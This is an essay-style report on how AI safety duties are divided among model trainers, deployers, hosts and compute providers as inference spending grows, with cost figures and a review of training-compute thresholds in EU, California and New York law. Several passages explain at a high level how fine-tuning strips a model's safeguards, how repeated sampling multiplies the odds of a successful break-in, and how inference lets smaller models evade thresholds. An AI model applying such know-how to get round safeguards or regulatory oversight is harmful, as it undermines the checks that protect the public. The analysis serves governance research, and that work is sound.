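# Where AI safety duties should sit as spending moves from training models to running them

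## Who trains, runs and houses an AI model

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build, run and use AI models. A legislator who wants to prevent a harm, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's computers, has to place the duty on somebody, and usually several companies helped produce the harmful answer. Lawmakers have so far placed the duty mainly on the company that trained the model. That choice is open to question now that AI companies spend a growing amount on running models as well as on building them.

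### Training, inference and weights

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. The trainer's computers process vast amounts of text and code and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. It doesn't change the weights, and every question requires a new computation.

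Training and inference overlap, which complicates any count of costs. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example. Cursor makes a tool for programmers, and it built its model Composer 2 by training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, further. In the last phase, the model attempted coding tasks, Cursor's system scored the attempts, and the training program adjusted the weights towards whatever had scored well. Each attempt is inference, although its whole purpose here was training. Cursor had another company, Fireworks AI, run the attempts, and it uploaded the changed weights after every training step so that Fireworks' copies of the model stayed up to date.

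Trainers also differ in whether they release the weights after training. The trainer of a closed-weight model shares the weights only with the hosts it contracts with, and outsiders pay to send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) classes Claude and Google's Gemini as closed, and DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as open. It adds that openness comes in degrees, since Meta calls its Llama models open but makes the heaviest users sign a licence. The most important difference for safety is that a trainer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied.

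### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool to find out why a program crashes and fix it. The request goes from the application to a model host, and then to the chips in a data centre. The companies along the way have quite different powers to read the request, change the answer and cut off the service.

The maker of the application is the deployer, meaning whoever puts a model to a use and sets its instructions, tools and spending limits. It can read everything the programmer types, and it usually adds a lot of text of its own. In Cursor's tool, the model receives a system message (standing instructions that the user did not write), details of recent files, the earlier conversation and the new request. The deployer can change the answer a lot through its choice of system message and tools. Composer 2 can edit files and run commands because Cursor connected it to tools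 that do this; without them, the same weights could only give advice. The deployer can also close the programmer's account.

The model host operates the servers that hold the weights and answer requests. In ordinary commercial services, the host can read requests because its software handles them in readable form. Its policies and contracts determine whether it keeps copies of requests and whether employees ever read them. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) serves many companies' models through a product called Bedrock. Under the rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, may block requests that appear to contain child sexual abuse images, and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or ignores its questions. Hosts can also alter answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models while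 they run, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell services with filters that block some outputs.

The chips often belong to yet another company, a compute provider, which rents out chips and data centres but does not operate the customer's model. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A compute provider knows who its customer is and how many chips the customer rents. Because the customer runs its own software on the machines, the provider does not ordinarily read individual requests and has no practical way to change a single answer. It can switch off the machines, but doing so cuts off every user of the customer's model at once.

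The company that trained a model shapes its answers in advance, through the weights, but may never see the requests. It reads them only if it also hosts the model or has a contract that lets it. On AWS's Bedrock service, contract changes altered who might read a request twice within about half a year. AWS runs other companies' models in accounts that the model makers cannot enter, as its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. But under the June 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers who wanted certain models had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with the models' makers. Security analysts at Securosis objected that regulated businesses and European organisations had chosen Bedrock because the model makers never saw their data. By November the terms had changed again, and the newer version of *Data retention* says that AWS currently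 shares no content with model makers. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models, but AWS now does the reviewing, using records it keeps for up to 30 days. Customers who have not agreed to this cannot call those models unless they qualify for an exemption.

When powers are scattered like this, it is hard to say who should answer for a harm. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered public documents on some 9,700 organisations and the links between them, and they warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that, because no single company has a complete picture of the chain, a law that puts the whole burden on one company makes it liable for things it neither knows nor controls. This argument is usually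 made against rules that put the whole burden on trainers, but it applies equally to rules that put it on hosts.

### One company, several roles

Trainer, deployer, model host and compute provider are roles, and a company can hold any number of them. OpenAI trains models, hosts them and deploys them in its own chatbot. Google trains Gemini, serves both Gemini and Claude to its cloud customers, and rents chips to Anthropic, a rival. An acquisition can also add to the roles a company holds. Cursor was an independent start-up when it released Composer 2 in March 2026; in August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it. SpaceX trains the Grok models and, according to Epoch AI, also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity.

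Legal terms don't match these roles exactly. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions are listed by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" can be the company that trains a model and puts it on the market, or one that builds an application on someone else's model and sells it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that buys a chatbot is therefore a deployer, even if the chatbot's maker sets all the instructions, but a hobbyist running a model at home is not.

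A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become a provider, but only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission expects this to be rare, but Composer 2 may be an exception. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes a Cursor employee as saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining (the first and broadest phase of training) came from Moonshot's base model and that Cursor did the rest. If that fraction holds for training compute as a whole, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, well above the one-third threshold.

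### Four cases

Most uses of a language model fit one of four arrangements.

| Case | Example from 2026 | Trainer | Deployer | Model host | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own service | ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Cloud resale | Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS's customer | AWS | Amazon's |
| Open-weight hosting | Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, then Cursor | Cursor | Fireworks AI | Rented chips |
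| Local use | GPT-OSS run with llama.cpp | OpenAI | The user | The user | The user's own |

The simplest arrangement is own service, in which a lab serves its own closed model. Duties on the trainer and the host then fall on the same company, although a separate company still houses the hardware.

In cloud resale, a cloud company serves a lab's closed model to its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 20 to 25 per cent of the revenue from running Claude in 2025. It also notes that the lab may lack operational control over the machines that run its model.

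In open-weight hosting, a start-up modifies an open model and serves it on rented chips. The work behind Cursor's Composer 2 was split further. Moonshot said, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform under a commercial partnership. Moonshot had trained the base model, Cursor had retrained it and Fireworks ran it. Customers had little chance of knowing this, because Cursor did not name the base model at launch. The Decoder reported that the base model's identity came out after Kimi employees looked into the new model.

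Retraining can also change what a model refuses to do. The software company Cognition built its SWE-1.7 model on the later Kimi K2.7. It said on X that K2.7 had completed 87 per cent of tasks that other models decline over human-rights concerns, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically for trustworthiness. Someone else could use the same technique to make a model refuse less. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small set of examples) removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the host's platform can remain in place.

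When a model runs locally, no platform can apply such controls. A user can download an open model, such as one of the GPT-OSS models, and run it with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. Nobody else receives the user's requests. Distribution still involves an intermediary. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open models, as nearly unavoidable because it hosts the files, converts them and supplies loading features that local programs build in. Hugging Face's influence mostly ends with the download, after which there is no account to suspend or log to inspect.

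### Monitoring, refusing and serving

The law could impose three different duties on any of these companies. A duty to monitor requires a company to watch for, record or report dangerous use or behaviour. A duty to refuse requires it to decline certain requests or customers. A duty to serve requires it to accept all lawful customers on reasonable and equal terms, as the law has long required of common carriers such as railways and telephone companies. The first two are safety duties, while the duty to serve comes from worries about market power and can conflict with the duty to refuse.

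In 2025, the start-up Windsurf sold a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. After press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan, who recount the episode, want a neutrality rule that would ban unjustified discrimination among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. They conclude that it would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The rule has exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

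If Windsurf's users had been sending requests that looked like preparation for break-ins, a duty to refuse would have required Anthropic to stop serving them quickly and on partial evidence. A duty to serve would have required it to continue unless an exception applied, and Windsurf would surely have replied that the security concern was a pretext for hurting a competitor. The real case was easy to judge only because an executive openly gave the commercial reason, whereas a company with the same motive and more cautious executives would have cited security.

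*The End of the Foundation Model Era (2026)* would leave even less room for refusal. It draws on how governments treat utilities and common carriers to argue that a supplier embedded in mission-critical work cannot keep discretion over service to lawful users. On that view, a host could not refuse a lawful government request, even if the host judged it dangerous.

The rules now in force mostly avoid these problems by using training-compute thresholds, which trigger legal duties when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A United States executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirements. Ansari finds that neither attaches any obligation to inference.

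Even if running AI models becomes more expensive than training them, that alone would not justify moving safety duties to the companies that run them. A duty works best at a control point, a place in the supply chain where a company can see harmful behaviour, can stop it and cannot easily be bypassed. Higher spending on inference might create such points among hosts and compute providers, or it might only raise their electricity bills without giving them more control.

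## Whether AI costs have moved from training to inference

Spending on both training and inference has grown enormously. The popular claim that costs have moved from training to inference rests on confusing four quantities: the price of a unit of output, the amount of computation a model uses on each task, a company's total inference bill, and inference's share of the company's total computing. The price can fall while the other three rise. A company's inference bill can also multiply while inference's share of its computing shrinks, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that something like this happened there in 2026.

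### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

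Many customers pay for a better model rather than take the saving from falling prices. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Hosts usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. In Vercel's figures for July 2026, reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, the average price per token fell while total spending rose 37 per cent. Anthropic's models accounted for 30 per cent of the tokens and 65.1 per cent of the spending, so their average token cost more than four times as much as other companies'.

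Models also do more computation per task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token requires another pass through the weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of o3, which OpenAI demonstrated using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Companies do this because it improves performance. On the evidence Ord cites, ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. But if each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same data centre can handle only one per cent as many tasks at once.

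A company's inference bill is roughly the price of computation, times the computation per task, times the number of tasks. Suppose the price falls to a tenth, each task takes 20 times as much computation, and customers bring three times as many tasks. The inference bill then rises sixfold. If the company's training bill started at the same size and rises eightfold over the same period, inference drops from 50 per cent of its computing costs to about 43 per cent, even though the company spends six times as much on it.

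Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls it a Jevons paradox when usage grows faster than costs fall. The paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The article gives a forecast of nearly $700 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital investments in 2026. That figure is weak evidence about inference spending because it includes leases and power contracts for capacity that nobody can use yet.

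Answers can get cheaper even when chips don't. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but hosts got more work out of each chip. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. By that estimate, a unit of computing power could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate measures what the chips could do, though, and their owners may have used them for something else.

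### Inference that the trainer pays for

The output of a lot of inference never reaches a customer. Ord separates inference at deployment, when people use a finished model, from inference during training, when developers use a model's outputs to help make a better one. Different companies pay for these two kinds of inference.

Deployment inference costs money with every task. The host usually pays first and tries to recover the cost from the deployer or the user. OpenAI, for example, charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most computation. If the weights are open, whoever runs the model pays instead of the trainer. The trainer pays for inference during training, but only once, however many people later use the model.

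Ord's clearest example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind started with a network that took a board position and estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. Two copies of the network, each coupled to a search program, then played 25,000 games against each other. The search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, which made the play stronger but used much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves that the network and the search had chosen together, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Playing the games was inference, but the results were used to improve the network's weights, so that a single call to the network could do some of what had previously taken thousands.

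Language model developers can similarly have a model write many proofs or programs, keep the ones that pass an automatic check, and train the next model on those. The coding attempts that Fireworks ran for Composer 2 were also part of Cursor's training costs. Ord wrote before it was clear which kind of inference would grow faster, and he expected companies to increase both. If most of the growth is in inference for training, total inference could rise greatly while the spending stays with the companies that train models.

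Labs also run finished models for their own staff. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (October 2026) reports how much OpenAI's researchers use agents that write and run code. The doubling is in the value of that use at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, so it is better evidence of growth in use than of OpenAI's costs.

Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs to see how labs allocate their computing, and it has started to publish some figures on its own internal use. The company estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its computing for AI research and development, and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12 per cent is only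 a rough measure of internal inference, because an agent can launch a training run as well as write code.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job on their chips as research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. Internal inference would include evaluations, the staff's coding agents and the practice attempts used to train models. The log would also record whether a customer's conversation went into training, since the same computation can serve a customer and later improve a model. Company accounts are much less detailed and at best distinguish the cost of serving customers from everything else, so they don't show inference for research and training separately from the rest of the research budget.

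### What companies spent in 2025

Epoch AI compared the computing bills of three companies, counting research and training together because the accounts do.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference for customers | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

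The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. Z.ai also releases open-weight models. When another company hosts one of them, that company pays for the inference, and the cost does not appear in Z.ai's accounts. The 5 per cent is therefore a good measure of Z.ai's own spending but a poor measure of how much inference is run on its models worldwide.

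The figures for Anthropic are less certain. The Information, a news site, reported that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Epoch AI treated the other 60 per cent, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference, although some of it may have gone on other things, and it calls its own estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". Still, the total of $6.8 billion for training and inference fits what Anthropic disclosed later. The research firm Sacra puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion, which would leave a plausible $2.4 billion for the last three.

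The best evidence for a shift is how OpenAI uses its computing. Research and development took a larger share than inference in 2024, but the two were roughly equal in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. "Training" in the popular claim therefore includes a lot of work that never directly produced a model for release.

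A lab's inference share depends partly on whether the lab or its cloud partner pays for the computing. OpenAI's even split probably leaves out the computing that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI estimates at up to roughly a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. Adding the full quarter would raise inference from 50 to 60 per cent of the computing behind OpenAI's models, but Microsoft bears the extra cost. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computing when a cloud company serves Claude, so its figures already include this use, which made up about 10 per cent of its computing in 2025.

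Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Payments to a cloud company can cover either training or inference, so this figure doesn't show how OpenAI's spending was split between them.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). This is one of the few 2026 disclosures that come with a breakdown of spending. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share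 of less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

Anthropic spent at most a third of $8.945 billion, or just under $3 billion, on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the true figure is close to that ceiling, it spent about as much in those six months as in all of 2025. Yet inference fell from about 40 per cent of its computing bill to less than 33 per cent. The cost of serving customers also fell relative to revenue, from about 60 cents per dollar in 2025, on Epoch AI's assumption, to at most about 18 cents in the first half of 2026.

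The comparison is rough, because The Information and the S-1 may separate research costs from service costs differently. But the difference would have to be fairly large for correcting it to reveal a move towards inference.

The later totals don't separate training from inference. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. That expense rose to 58 per cent of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives second-quarter figures of $5.6 billion for computing and $11.6 billion for revenue, a ratio of 48 per cent.

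Sacra points out that the 58 per cent figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so it does not measure the cost of running Claude alone. Anthropic attributed the worse ratio mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which can be used to train models as well as run them.

Epoch AI's November data also give only total spending, without separating training from inference. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is also a total.

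Spending commitments for future years are even harder to divide between training and inference. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure. Ord notes that a lab can run a model on the same chips that trained it. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to chips across several cloud companies. The company can presumably shift capacity between research and customers as demand changes, so a contract for chips doesn't fix the split in advance.

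There is some reason to expect research budgets to keep up with inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI agents, and researchers use computing to test their ideas. Labour and computing each make the other more valuable. If agents double the effective amount of labour, an extra chip for experiments yields nearly 1.5 times as much progress as before, so the lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips. Better agents would then increase both inference inside the lab and the number of experiments. The exponents are a modelling choice, but Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

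### Computing outside the leading labs

Company accounts cover only part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Epoch measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

The estimate depends on how quickly new chips enter service. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's later central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million or 51 per cent of 12 million. The labs' share was therefore probably less than half.

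The remaining computing has many uses, so its size does not show that other companies run most language models. Epoch AI does not fully break it down, but says it probably goes to smaller language-model developers, hosts of open-weight models, image and video generators, and tools for biology and robotics, among others. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a lot of it. Outside estimates for mid-2025 divided Meta's AI chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI. At Google, about half of the machine-learning computing goes to the cloud business, which serves Gemini to companies and rents capacity to outsiders. Any of these uses can involve training as well as inference.

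Cloud resale looks fairly small on this scale. The computing that the big cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms might add about 5 percentage points to the leading labs' share of the world total.

The labs' share was also growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration by Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power, keep growing a third faster than the total, and have about 80 per cent within five years. The chip industry may well fail to supply that much, but for now computing power is concentrating in companies that train models.

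### Whose costs have shifted

The premise that spending has moved from training to inference holds best for companies that train little or nothing. A company that only hosts other people's models spends nearly all of its computing budget on inference, and its bill grows as customers use the models more. The same is true on a tiny scale of someone who runs GPT-OSS at home and pays for the electricity. When a cloud company resells access to another company's models, their contract determines who pays for inference. Growth in the use of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud therefore adds to Microsoft's costs, while growth in the use of Claude on Amazon's cloud adds to Anthropic's.

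Spending at the leading labs has at most partly moved from training to inference. OpenAI's spending shifted towards inference in 2025, but only to about an even split, and Anthropic's appears to have shifted towards training in 2026. These two companies have the largest inference bills among those with published or reported figures. A safety duty based only on inference spending would therefore fall first on companies that already have duties as trainers.

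## Whether control over a model follows the spending

The case for moving safety duties away from trainers is stronger if it rests on capability rather than spending. If a model can do more when someone runs it for longer, whoever runs it may have some control over its behaviour that the trainer lacks, whichever company pays.

### Four tests for a control point

A company is a control point for a harmful use of AI if it passes four tests. It can both see the behaviour and stop it. Only a few companies are in that position, so a regulator could realistically supervise them all. People who want the behaviour can't easily get it elsewhere.

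A trainer does well on these tests before it releases a model. It can see much of what the model does by evaluating it, and it can retrain the model or hold it back. Few companies are in this position because frontier training takes immense resources, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026). Anyone trying to bypass the trainer would have to steal the weights or find a comparable model.

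After release, a trainer's control over a model depends on how the model is distributed. A lab that serves its own model receives every request and can refuse it. When a cloud company resells the model, the trainer may see none of the requests. Anthropic, for example, has to rely on what AWS tells it about the use of Claude on Bedrock, although it can still end the contract or supply a changed model. Once a trainer has published the weights, it can't see what people do with them or stop them.

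Open models also weaken the position of trainers that never release their weights, because a closed model's refusal achieves little if an open model will do the same job. Goemans and colleagues accept that governing AI through its trainers largely depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones.

### The argument for moving the duties

The argument for giving safety duties to the companies that run models has four premises:

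1. What a model can do depends partly on the computation used while it runs.
2. Rules triggered by training compute miss that part.
3. The companies that run models can see and stop things that trainers cannot.
4. Safety duties belong with whoever can see and stop the harm.

If all of this is true, at least some safety duties should sit with the companies that run models. None of the premises is about who pays for inference. Growing inference bills matter to the argument only as a sign that computation at run time is contributing more to what models can do.

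### What a model gains from more computation

A model can give better answers with the same weights if it uses more computation, most simply by reasoning for longer. Each intermediate step becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can break up a problem, catch a mistake and try again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord compared this to giving an employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a client's report instead of ten.

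Another way is to run the model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model breaks into a program on 2 per cent of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. The method works only if someone can recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise in a break-in, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and much harder to recognise in something like a business plan.

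Tools give a model information that its weights don't contain. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, so the model can guess where a flaw is and run the program to check. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tried to measure how much training this extra computation can replace. The study took published test results, grouped the models by estimated training compute, and averaged the ten best results at each level of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens to score 70 per cent. Models with ten times as much training needed only 111,300. The less-trained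 models could therefore catch up by using about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the trade-off at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts imply about 1.2.)

The study also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, running each at different levels of reasoning effort with its weights unchanged. Scores usually rose with effort. But the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times as much training as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained more from extra reasoning on the harder tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. However, the smaller model gained more on one test of tool-using agents.

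These results also support the main objection to the premise, that the trained model still limits what extra computation can achieve. Every group of models in the study reached a point where more tokens stopped helping. Repeated sampling doesn't help either if a model's chance of success on each attempt is zero. Models also have to learn to use long reasoning. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) changed this. Some of the apparent gain from inference therefore comes from training, but only shows up when the model runs.

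Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that extra computation makes weaker models more capable even if it doesn't improve the best ones, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. This seems right, and it matters more for misuse than for ordinary business. An attacker may need only a few good answers, while a company with a million customers can't afford a thousand times the computation for each one.

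### What the training thresholds catch

Three of the main laws on frontier AI use training-compute thresholds.

| Law | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

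Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law has changed the most. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that "large" developers, who have the heaviest duties, are now defined by revenue instead of compute. The threshold is $500 million a year. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November.

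These thresholds cover more inference than critics sometimes suggest. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The New York text is almost identical. Reinforcement learning consists largely of practice attempts, which the model makes by running inference, so inference like that which Fireworks ran for Cursor should count towards the total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reads the EU threshold the same way.

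None of the thresholds counts the computation customers use once the model is finished. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer, however much inference it runs.

Still, a threshold only determines which companies have duties, and those duties can cover how a model is used. Under the New York text, a large developer must manage catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models and normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The premise is therefore largely wrong for models above the threshold, because the law does regulate inference, though it does so through the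 company that trained the model.

The reporting duty has a weakness, though. The 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer whose model runs on other companies' servers may never learn enough for the deadline to start.

EU law can also reach models below its threshold. Ord points out that the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and that the Act's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. *California SB 53* (2025) offers no such alternative to its threshold, but in its findings the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. According to Moses's *California State Politics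 AI Safety Overview* (2026), in September 2026 the governor ordered recommendations on measures including mandatory independent checks and "kill switches".

### How far a small model can climb

The clearest gap in the thresholds is a model trained with less computation than they specify but run with a great deal of it. Ord's original essay gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times as much inference, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. That is above both the European and the American thresholds, yet the model would have had no further training.

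Ord concluded in the essay that inference scaling threatened to "break" the whole approach, but by October 2025 he had softened this view. In the later paper, he uses the same example but says it "complicates" the use of thresholds and that regulators need not abandon them. Heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those that used the most computing overall. Ord also acknowledges that gains from inference often level off.

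Ruiloba Portilla's study, a direct reply to Ord, concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful because training compute still limits what inference can add. The author wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposal depends on thresholds working, but the views in the study are the author's own.

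Ord's and Ruiloba Portilla's estimates are closer than they look. Ord's rule of thumb counts a tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Four tenfold increases in inference then count as 2.8 in pretraining, which takes the model from 10²⁴ to about 10²⁶·⁸. Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, 1.4 tenfold increases in inference for one in training, is almost the same, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7.

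The GPQA comparison covers one tenfold step in training, whereas Ord's example needs that rate to hold over nearly three such steps. On this evidence, a model with a tenth of the threshold amount of training can catch up with one at the threshold, at least on a science test, but there is no similar evidence for a model with a thousandth of that amount.

The reply has gaps too. It relies on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models, and it doesn't measure repeated sampling, which is probably the best method for an attacker. It also finds that, on most of the tests, models can now use more tokens before they stop improving, so a regulator who accepted the study's conclusion would still have to keep checking it.

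Ord argues that adding inference to the threshold would shift the rules from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects. The same weights would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and nobody could tell in advance which customers would cross it. One alternative is a lower training threshold for models with post-training that lets them use a lot of inference, though Ord admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines.

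*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes changing the tests and records instead. It describes three gaps in the current rules and suggests a reform for each.

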